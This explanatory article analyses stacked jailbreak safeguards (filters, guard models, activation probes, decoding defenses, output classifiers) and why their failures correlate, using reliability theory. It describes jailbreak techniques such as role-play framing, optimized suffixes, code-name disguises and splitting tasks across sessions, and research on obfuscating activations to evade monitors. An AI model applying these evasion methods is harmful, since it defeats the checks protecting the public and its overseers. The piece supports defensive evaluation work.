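# Layered safeguards in AI generation pipelines: does stacking them multiply protection, or do they fail together?

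## What are the layers of a defended generation pipeline, and why are they stacked?

Layered safeguards are protective components that developers place around a generative AI model so that a harmful request must pass all of them to produce a harmful answer. The protected model, called the target model, is usually a large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each component is a layer, and the layers together form a stack. Some layers check the user's request before the target model processes it. Others take measurements inside the target model, change how it generates text, or check its output.

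Developers also train their models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with a biological weapon, and users keep finding ways around the training. A jailbreak is an input crafted to obtain content that the system should refuse. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a transformation. The attacker takes a plain harmful request P, which the model would refuse, and turns it into another prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the answer to T(P) fulfils the intent of P. They judge the answer against P, not T(P), because the two prompts may share few words. Attackers present a request as role-play, append strings of characters found by an optimization program, use a second language model to rewrite the request until something works, or lead up to it over a long conversation. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful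 requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need to find a new one for each request.

Prompt injection differs in where the hostile text comes from. An assistant that processes web pages or email may follow instructions that a third party has planted there, often with the user as the victim.

Xu and colleagues sort the published defenses into five groups: filters on the input, safety text in the system prompt, fine-tuning, interventions while the model computes its answer, and filters on the output. They apply to a request in roughly that order. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write ransomware, but presents the request as a scene from a novel in which a hacker explains his code to an apprentice.

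### Checks on the request

The cheapest input layer is a statistical filter. It measures how predictable the text of the request is, commonly as perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. Some versions compute the score over a short sliding window, because a long fluent request would otherwise dilute a short stretch of gibberish. The method suits one family of attacks, in which a search program uses the model's gradients to find a suffix of near-random tokens that makes the target model comply.

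*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows the filter's limits in an experiment with a seven-layer stack built around two small open-weight models. The filter in that stack used a window of 16 tokens and a threshold that blocked 1% of ordinary instructions. It stopped all 100 prompts that carried an optimized suffix, but none of the 100 that another search program had assembled from fluent English sentences. The ransomware scene would also pass, because a competently written scene is predictable text whatever the request.

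A guard model is a separate language model, trained or prompted to classify requests or answers as harmful based on their meaning. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. In the same experiment, a guard model with eight billion parameters blocked between 96% and 98% of the harmful prompts, whether they were plain, had a suffix added or were disguised in fluent text. Purpose-built guards are not always better than general-purpose models. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) assembled defended pipelines from open models, and the best classifier it found was Google's general-purpose Gemma 2 with a handful of worked examples in its prompt.

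A guard model requires an extra model call for each text it checks. It works from that text alone, without access to the target model's computations or to facts the text does not contain. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that the difference between a lawful penetration test and a break-in is who is doing the work and under what authorization. Because an authorized tester and an intruder can send the same words, the company also controls who gets access to what.

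In prompt hardening, the developer adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, or wraps the user's message in a reminder to behave responsibly. This changes the target model's input but doesn't block anything, so it helps only as far as the model follows the developer's instructions over the user's. It does help somewhat in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions on its consumer site improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

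### Measurements inside the target model

As the target model processes the novel scene, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and transforms them through dozens of successive steps. An activation probe takes the numbers at one of these steps and computes a score from them. In the simplest case the score is

s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless text, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target model has to compute h anyway, so the probe is almost free. That makes it practical to run on all traffic. The drawback is that a probe fits one model only. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safeguards of the company's strongest public model at its release, notes that activation patterns differ across models and that each model therefore needs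 its own classifiers.

Anthropic argues that the internal representations a probe reads are much harder for attackers to manipulate than a model's final output. But the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed attached to the middle of their weaker model caught 89% of plain harmful requests and none of the optimized fluent ones, whose scores the attack had moved into the range of harmless text. On the other model, which has had stronger safety training, a probe of the same design blocked 49% of the fluent prompts. These results are limited evidence against Anthropic's argument, because the experiment used a simple probe on a small model and let the search program test every candidate prompt against the probe before choosing one, which an outsider attacking a commercial system cannot do. Still, they show that access to activations does not guarantee protection by itself.

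Training works on the model's internal computation directly. Ordinary refusal training teaches the target model to decline, and it counts as a layer because an attack has to get past that refusal too. Circuit breaking, a more invasive method, trains the model to redirect the activations that normally lead to a harmful answer. If a jailbreak gets the model to start writing the ransomware, the text that follows should break down into refusal or nonsense. The method does not depend on recognizing the request, because it acts on the internal states that produce the harm, whichever prompt led to them. However, it covers only harms resembling those in the training data, and as with all fine-tuning, the developer has to repeat the work for every new model.

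### Interventions while the model writes

The first few tokens of an answer strongly affect the rest. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually complies. Attackers exploit this. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's search programs maximize the probability of a compliant opening over its first twelve tokens. A refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, is fixed text in the system prompt that makes the model more likely to open with a refusal.

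The next layer changes decoding. At each position, the target model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one. A defense such as SafeDecoding compares these probabilities with those from a copy of the model fine-tuned for safety, then shifts the choice toward tokens the safer copy favors. This requires control over the model's internals, and it is least effective when an answer starts out harmless and turns harmful halfway through.

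Voting over perturbed copies makes several copies of the request, randomly swaps some characters in each, runs the target model on all of them and goes with the majority. It works against optimized suffixes because a few typos break their carefully chosen token sequences, but a human-readable story remains understandable. With four copies and a tenth of the characters swapped, the safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack cut a suffix attack's success rate from 32% to 5%, but the fluent attack's only from 74% to 65%. The safeguard also multiplies the computation needed for generation by the number of copies.

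Chatbots display their text as they write it, so a check on the completed answer may come after the user has read most of the ransomware code. Developers can run a classifier on the partial text or on the activations as each token appears. OpenAI describes a system in which classifiers monitor the activations during generation and pause the output when they detect a suspicious pattern. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful, and the text either resumes or stops permanently.

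### Checks on the answer

An output classifier has an advantage over every check on the request because it examines the answer itself. A user may disguise a request for ransomware by claiming to be a novelist, but the working code would still be in the answer. The layer can block the answer, revise it or substitute a refusal. In a variant called self-review, the target model, or another copy of it, judges the answer it has just produced. This needs no new model, but the reviewer shares whatever misjudgment let the answer through the first time.

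However, a request can also disguise the answer by telling the model to use harmless code names for dangerous things. The output then looks innocent on its own, so Anthropic moved to a classifier that judges the request and answer together.

Agents are models that use tools and take actions as well as produce text, so stopping their output late may not help. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside its agents that checks their reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized behavior and can pause or end the conversation. The company concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

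A patient attacker can also divide a project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over many sessions or accounts. No check on a single exchange will catch this. Offline monitoring of accounts can, but only after the exchanges have taken place, and it can lead to restrictions or a ban.

### Measuring protection and its cost

The usual measure of an attack on a stack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. If an attacker tries 200 harmful requests and 30 get harmful answers, the rate is 15%. A single layer has a miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, which can differ from the attack success rate. If the guard model in this example let 40 of the 200 requests through, its miss rate is 20%, and the target model must have refused 10 of those 40 on its own.

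Any layer can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, so the miss rate means little without the false-refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the system blocks or declines. Even a small false-refusal rate matters because most requests are legitimate. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.05% for its newer classifiers over a month of real use, which would still produce 500 refusals per million legitimate requests.

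Blocking more harmful requests tends to mean blocking more benign ones too. SecureBio, an outside organization that tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, found that the system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, the share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3% between the same two models. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers with a "safety margin", so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and accepts that this also blocks benign work.

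An attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. An adaptive attack, developed against the specific defense it faces, may succeed far more often than a fixed list of known jailbreaks. The likelihood filter, for example, stopped every suffix but no fluent prompt. How the list is chosen matters too. With the other safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI points out that it built the set from prompts designed to break its earlier models, which exaggerates how weak those models are in ordinary use. To test whether Astra's resistance generalized, the company took half the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in training.

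Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and a hundred attempts, that chance is about 63%. OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with adaptive, multi-turn attackers, where the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts in the attacker's budget.

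### Where the idea of stacking comes from

No layer described so far stops everything. The usual response is defense in depth, which means putting several imperfect barriers in a row so that one catches what another misses. The phrase is older than cybersecurity, to which McKenzie and colleagues trace it. Military planners used it for successive lines of defense, and nuclear engineers used it for the series of barriers between reactor fuel and the public.

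The usual picture of layered safeguards is the "Swiss cheese" model, developed in the 1990s by James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and medicine. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hole in one slice does no harm while there is solid cheese behind it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up.

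Both ideas assume that the holes in different layers mostly do not line up. Reason thought this assumption could fail, since in his account the holes open, close and move, and poor management decisions can create several at once. The assumption is even shakier for a language model, because jailbreakers search for a path through the layers, unlike the hazards an airline faces. Some attackers now break a stack one layer at a time.

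Writing on AI security has mostly assumed that different safeguards fail independently. The usual argument is that safeguards such as a perplexity filter and a guard model work in very different ways, so they presumably miss different things. Alotaibi and Ahmed found stacking recommended across the literature, in one case explicitly because different defenses probably make uncorrelated mistakes, but they found no earlier work that had measured whether this was true for any pair of safeguards.

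### Who uses stacks now

Two of the leading developers describe such systems in detail in 2026 documents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the model's release, summarizes the company's approach as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. Besides the activation classifiers that can pause the stream, the system card describes a fast classifier that scans the messages of every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. Flagged content goes to a second, reasoning model, which determines where it falls in a list of threats and blocks the high-risk cases.

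Anthropic has a similar arrangement for cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, a flagged request then falls back to an older, less capable model. Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone may use it, while organizations must apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model. McKenzie and colleagues noted in mid-2025 that Google DeepMind had announced plans for layered defenses.

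Counting components overstates the depth of these systems. When a lightweight classifier selects which conversations a more compute-intensive one examines, an attack that gets past the first never reaches the second. The pair saves computation and reduces false refusals, but it is only one obstacle because an attacker needs to fool just one of the two. Trained refusals are a separate obstacle, because the target model can still decline a request that no classifier has flagged.

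At least one developer deliberately tries to make its layers independent. OpenAI keeps the biology part of its refusal training separate from the training of its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". But separately trained layers may still miss the same attacks, because some requests are hard for any safeguard to recognize and because all the layers protect the same model against the same attacker. How much protection a second layer adds depends on how likely it is to stop the attacks that get past the first.

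## When does a second layer multiply protection?

Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful cases and another misses 20%. If the second also misses 20% of the cases that get past the first, the pair misses 20% of 10%, or 2%. The usual argument for stacking relies on this multiplication, which is correct only if the cases that get past the first layer are no harder for the second than harmful cases in general. If the second layer instead misses 80% of the cases that get past the first, the pair misses 8%, only slightly less than the 10% the first layer misses alone. Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish the two situations, because the individual miss rates are the same in both.

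### The joint miss rate of two layers

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that both layers miss. To derive it, let b₁ be 1 if the first layer misses a case and 0 if it stops the case, and define b₂ in the same way for the second layer. The averages of b₁ and b₂ over all cases are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product b₁·b₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here means

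cov(b₁, b₂) = P(both miss) − p₁·p₂

Dividing this covariance by the standard deviations of b₁ and b₂ gives the failure correlation, φ. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + φ·√( p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂) )

The first term, the product of the two layers' miss rates, is the miss rate the pair would have if the layers failed independently. For individual rates of 10% and 20%, that term is 2% and the square root is 12%, so the pair's miss rate is 2% + φ × 12%. That is 2% when φ is 0 and 8% when φ is 0.5.

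Alotaibi and Ahmed, who apply the formula to jailbreak safeguards, stress that both layers must judge the same input. If the first layer rewrites the prompt or adds text to it, the second judges a different input, and the formula no longer describes the pair exactly.

A correlation can normally go up to 1, but for these two layers φ stops at 0.67. The pair cannot miss more cases than the better layer misses alone, which is 10%, and 2% + φ × 12% reaches 10% when φ is 0.67. At that point every case that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one. A φ of 1 would require the two layers to miss exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one misses twice as many as the other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of the gates that check an AI agent's actions, gives the general ceiling for p₁ no larger than p₂:

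φmax = √( p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)) )

The maximum possible φ, reached when the layers' misses overlap completely, matters when comparing pairs. A φ of 0.5 is three quarters of the maximum for layers that miss 10% and 20%, but only half the maximum for two layers that both miss 10%. φ can also be negative if the layers tend to miss different cases. For the layers that miss 10% and 20%, the lowest possible φ is −0.17, which occurs when no case gets past both.

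A correlated layer can still be worth having. At a φ of 0.5, adding the weaker layer to the better one lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8%, and adding the better one to the weaker lowers it from 20% to 8%. In general, a second layer lowers the miss rate by

p₁ · (1 − P(second misses | first missed))

which is above zero as long as the second layer stops anything that the first lets through. The weaker layer becomes useless only when φ is at its ceiling.

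The same φ raises the combined miss rate further above the independence prediction, in relative terms, when the individual layers are better. If two layers each miss 10% and φ is 0.1, the pair misses 1.9% instead of 1%, about twice the prediction. If each misses only 1%, the same φ gives 0.109% instead of 0.01%, about eleven times the prediction. A small correlation can therefore account for nearly all the remaining risk in a strong stack.

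### Why independent designs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, a method dating from 1978 in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. It was always expensive, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write them cheaply. The original hope was that teams working separately would make different mistakes, so their programs would rarely fail on the same input.

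Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed mathematically that working apart is not enough. They start from a function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Applied to safeguards, x is a harmful case and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen layer misses it, so θ measures case difficulty. Now take two layers whose developers worked entirely independently. On any single case, the probability that both miss is θ(x)², an exact multiplication. But a stack faces many different cases, and its joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all of them. By the definition of variance,

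E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average over cases. The first term on the right is again the independence prediction. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the two layers fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even if their designs have nothing in common.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy, and a layer misses 1% of those. The other 10% are hard, and a layer misses 91% of those. Its overall miss rate is

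0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

and the joint miss rate of two such layers is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

In this example, each layer misses 10% and the pair misses 8.3%, although multiplying their miss rates gives 1%. In the first formula, φ is 0.81. The two layers share no code, training data or method, and their misses overlap only because the same cases are hard for both.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains this result. One program's failure is evidence that the input was difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. In the example, 10% of all cases are hard, but 91% of the cases that get past the first layer are hard, so the second layer misses 83% of what reaches it.

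Further layers don't help much either. A third layer of the same kind lowers the miss rate from 8.3% to 7.5%, and ten layers still miss 3.9%. If the layers failed independently, ten would miss one in ten billion. Yang measures this loss by the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate, which is about 1.1 for the pair here.

Eckhardt and Lee show that components which rarely fail are not necessarily close to independent, because the departure from independence depends on how much the difficulty of inputs varies, whatever its average. In one of their calculations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but with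 the varying difficulty it takes seventeen.

In that calculation, majority voting can do harm on inputs where more than half of all programs fail, because each additional voter makes a wrong majority more likely. A stack of safeguards avoids this problem because any one layer can block a request, so an additional filter cannot let through anything the others would have stopped.

### An experiment with 27 programs

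Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how much difficulty varies in practice, and chose the numbers in their examples themselves. Knight and Leveson ran a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object.

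Before entering the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests. Each test produced 241 values, including intermediate results, and any disagreement with a trusted reference program counted as a failure.

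Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that prediction. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

In some pairs, one program failed on every test that the other failed. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 of the million tests. Program 20, written in California, failed on 936, including all 323 that program 8 failed. Two independent programs with those failure rates would fail together less than once in a million tests on average. The pair's φ is 0.59, the maximum possible for such unequal failure rates. Adding program 20 as a backup to program 8 would have prevented none of program 8's failures. This is an extreme case, and many pairs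 had no failures in common.

The shared faults came from misunderstandings that several programmers had independently. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

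Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory of varying difficulty. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch one programmer's slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share, so shared misconceptions would make up more of the remaining faults. The experiment could not separate these explanations. It was also limited by being a university study, with mostly inexperienced programmers, a single task and programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines.

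Redundancy still had value despite this result. Littlewood and colleagues point to a less famous part of the analysis, in which Knight and Leveson examined all the possible groups of three programs deciding by majority vote. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, but the variation was wide, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some individual programs. A theory about averages can therefore support redundancy as a strategy, but only measuring a particular combination can show how reliable it is.

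### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee use the same difficulty function for every component, which is pessimistic when the components work in different ways. Gibberish is easy for a perplexity filter to detect, whatever trouble it causes a guard model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to components developed by different methods, each with a difficulty function of its own. The joint failure rate for methods A and B becomes

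E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance, which can be negative, now replaces the variance, which could only raise the chance that both layers fail. If the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, both layers fail on the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much overlap a pair of layers can tolerate. Suppose again that 10% of cases are hard for each layer, though not necessarily the same 10%, and that each layer misses 91% of its hard cases and 1% of the rest.

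| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 8.3% |
| Half | 4.2% |
| One in ten | 1.0% |
| None | 0.2% |

Multiplication is exactly right when one in ten of A's hard cases is also hard for B, the same proportion as among all cases. With less overlap, it overestimates how much gets through. Two layers that share half their hard cases let through four times as much as multiplication predicts, even though they may seem diverse.

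Developers can try to produce such differences on purpose. In software, they have required teams to use different programming languages or testing methods, as Airbus did for flight controls. OpenAI made a similar attempt when it kept some of its refusal training separate from its classifier training. Littlewood and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect some benefit from forced differences, since different methods will probably never produce identical difficulty functions. But they see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

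Diversity improves a stack only if the more diverse layer is also reasonably good at stopping harmful cases. In the example, two layers with the same hard cases together miss 8.3% of harmful cases. Replacing one of them with a completely independent layer that misses 90% raises the joint miss rate to 9%.

### The beta factor for common causes

Engineers who certify safety equipment for power stations and chemical plants have to estimate dependence without running a million tests. Their most common tool is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with the other components. Such a cause might be a blocked pipe that feeds two pressure sensors, or a technician who miscalibrates both. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that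 crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

If each of two components fails with probability p when needed, and one ignores how faults build up between maintenance checks, the model gives

P(both fail) ≈ ((1−β)·p)² + β·p

For two components that each fail once in a thousand times, a β of 5% gives a joint failure probability of about 51 in a million, compared with 1 in a million if they failed independently. Almost all of the risk comes from the common-cause term, β·p. Adding components shrinks the independent-failure term but not this one, because the model assumes that every common cause disables all the components at once. The joint failure probability therefore can't fall below β·p.

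The international standard IEC 61508 estimates β with a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make the decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry the decisions out. Even the best score leaves some dependence, so under this method no amount of separation justifies a full multiplication. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary and are not explained.

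When two components fail at the same low rate, β and φ are nearly equal. These ranges therefore offer a rough comparison for safeguards, but they describe industrial equipment and come from expert judgment, so they can't replace measuring the safeguards.

### False alarms add up

An attack has to get past every layer, but a legitimate request needs only one layer to object for the system to refuse it. False alarms therefore accumulate as developers add layers. If f₁ and f₂ are the false-refusal rates of two layers, the rate for the pair is

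f₁ + f₂ − P(both object)

Two independent layers that each refuse 1% of legitimate requests refuse 1.99% together, and seven refuse 6.8%. The total is lower if the layers tend to refuse the same legitimate requests. Correlated misses, by contrast, let more harmful requests through. The best pair would therefore refuse the same legitimate requests and miss different harmful ones. Developers need to measure both correlations, because one does not determine the other.

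A second layer stops more harmful requests but also refuses more legitimate ones, and the tradeoff is worse when the layers tend to miss the same harmful requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A first layer that misses 10% of harmful requests lets 100 through. A second layer that misses 20% on its own stops 80 of those if the layers' misses are independent, but only 20 if their correlation (φ) is 0.5. If each layer independently refuses 1% of legitimate requests, the second adds about 9,900 false refusals. That is about 120 for each additional harmful request stopped in the independent case, and about 500 in the correlated case.

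A developer with a fixed limit on false refusals cannot add a second layer without making the filtering less strict. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each of two layers might have to refuse only 0.5% of legitimate requests, and each would then usually miss more harmful ones. The stack should therefore be compared with the best single layer that has the same total false-refusal rate. If the two layers are strongly correlated, the stack may miss more harmful requests than that single layer, even though adding the second layer with nothing else changed would have lowered the miss rate.

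### What repeated tries do to a small miss rate

The joint miss rate so far covers a single attempt, but an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. A 1% miss rate per try gives a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent tries. At 2%, the rate predicted for the first pair of layers if they fail independently, an attacker needs 35 tries for a better-than-even chance, compared with nine at 8%.

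To keep the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds down to 1%, a stack needs a joint miss rate of about 0.01% per try. Two independent layers that each miss 1% would be just enough. If the layers' misses were instead correlated with a φ of 0.1, the joint miss rate would be 0.109%, and the chance over 100 tries would rise to about 10%.

These figures assume that each try is an independent draw, and varying difficulty complicates that too. In the earlier example, two layers together miss 8.3% of harmful requests. If difficulty belongs to the request itself, whatever words the attacker uses, then every try at a hard request has an 83% chance of getting past both layers, and the request will almost certainly succeed within a few tries. An easy request gets through on 1 try in 10,000, so it has about a 1% chance of succeeding over 100 tries. After 100 tries at each request, attackers have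 obtained answers to about 11% of the requests. Treating the tries as independent draws at 8.3% would have predicted nearly 100%.

If wording mainly determines how hard a request is to catch, the pessimistic figure is closer to the truth, because each rewording gives an attacker another chance to find a hard case. Jailbreaks work by changing how a request is phrased, which suggests wording matters a great deal. Some requests may still be caught however they are worded. Resending the same text accomplishes little against a filter that always gives the same result for it, but it can work against a target model whose output is partly random.

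### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution that describes ordinary use. Knight and Leveson also generated their tests at random. Assuming random inputs is reasonable for radar echoes or reactor temperatures, which do not depend on where the program's faults are. It is not reasonable for jailbreak prompts, because the people who write them search for those faults.

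In the example with 10% hard cases, suppose an attacker learns to recognize the hard cases and submits nothing else. The layers haven't changed, but each now misses 91% of attacks, and the two together miss 83%. Because all the remaining cases are equally difficult, the layers now fail independently, so φ is zero and multiplying their miss rates (0.91 × 0.91) gives the correct combined rate. The pair would pass a test for independence while stopping only one attack in six.

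A miss rate or a φ therefore depends on the cases tested as well as on the layers. Yang notes that the agent gates faced prepared examples and no attacker who adapted to them. Yang warns that even if the gates' protection multiplies almost perfectly on those examples, this offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the actions that all of them miss.

The beta factor has the same problem. Engineers estimate how often a shared cause will occur from experience with similar equipment and from the precautions a plant has taken. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that in security the common cause is the adversary, who can look for weaknesses the layers share. The three parts' shared vulnerability did not make the vibration that brought down the aircraft more frequent, but a jailbreak that gets past every layer will be used again. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt may also find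 such a jailbreak in far fewer tries than the joint miss rate suggests.

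## What could make different safeguards miss the same attack?

Some attacks are harder to catch than others, and this case difficulty makes even layers with nothing in common miss some of the same ones. The layers of a real stack usually have much in common. They protect the same target model, several may read the same activations, and any language models among them were trained on much of the same text. Their developers may also have trained or tested them against a single definition of harm. Any of these could raise the failure correlation, φ, above the level that case difficulty alone produces. The remedy depends on which of them is responsible. For example, buying a guard model from another vendor does not fix a weakness in the target model.

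### One target model behind several layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed started from the hypothesis that safeguards fail together because they surround the same model, which the paper calls a shared substrate. A refusal-priming prompt, a vote over perturbed copies and an activation probe seem very different, but all three depend on how the target model reacts to a request. An input that pushes the model out of its usual safe behavior could therefore disrupt all three at once.

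The hypothesis builds on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When tested on the text of harmful answers, safety-trained chat models and their base models, which lack that training, assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and fairly similar ones to the rest.

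A base model can refuse most harmful requests without safety training if its answer begins with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead began a safety-trained model's answer with a few tokens of harmful text, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

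Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

Several other safeguards, including refusal priming, also act on the opening tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports that *SafeDecoding*, which shifts token choices toward a safer copy of the model, protects the first two tokens, and that a related defense called MOGU protects the first five. A prompt that gets the target model through its opening tokens without refusing may therefore defeat trained refusals, priming and these decoding defenses together.

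But the mechanism can't explain failures in layers that don't use the target model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a different target, their guard model blocked the same share of each kind of attack as before, and only the probes' block rates changed.

A model's activations can also still reveal harm after its refusal has failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through an answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation was clearer when the tokens were further into the answer. A probe reading those activations could catch a harmful answer that the model should have refused at the start.

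Training can also make refusal less shallow, so that it depends less on an answer's opening tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust to attacks on those tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal as the norm, and instead trains the model to assess the request and record a decision before it responds.

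This kind of training could be used to test the shared-substrate hypothesis. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that if the target model causes the correlation, deepening its refusals should lower φ between otherwise unchanged layers. Their experiment did not vary the depth of refusal. They concluded that a shared substrate is not needed to explain their data, since case difficulty accounted for most of the overlap on their main target.

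### Activations an attacker can reshape

Activation monitors seem independent of other safeguards because an attacker writes the prompt but doesn't set the activations directly. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested how much an attacker could still control the activations.

The monitors did well against existing jailbreaks. For the typical jailbreak method, two kinds of probe caught more than 90% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even though their training data contained no jailbreaks. The researchers then built attacks designed to produce both a harmful answer and a low monitor score. These attacks could often cut the share of cases the probes caught from 100% to zero, while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked.

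The most successful attacks needed full access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial system don't have. Attacks that used ordinary text and required only the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score were less successful. The researchers had to construct a new text attack for each request and found none that worked across requests.

Evasion carried over between monitors, which is the more worrying result for stacks. Attacks optimized against a detector of unusual activations also fooled probes trained to recognize harm, and attacks on probes that read the model's answer also fooled probes that read the request. Two monitors that read the same model may therefore add little to each other, even if their designs differ. Even after more than 70 rounds in which the defender retrained on the latest evasions, the attacker could still find new ones.

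On the complex task of writing database queries, a model did get more queries wrong when the researchers made it avoid alerting a monitor for such code. An attacker who needs difficult, working code may have to accept worse results to stay hidden.

Work at Google DeepMind since then has not removed the weakness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe research behind the probes that now screen for cyber misuse in the company's Gemini models. They report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They also combined a probe with a separate language model that judged only the cases where the probe was unsure, less than 10% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

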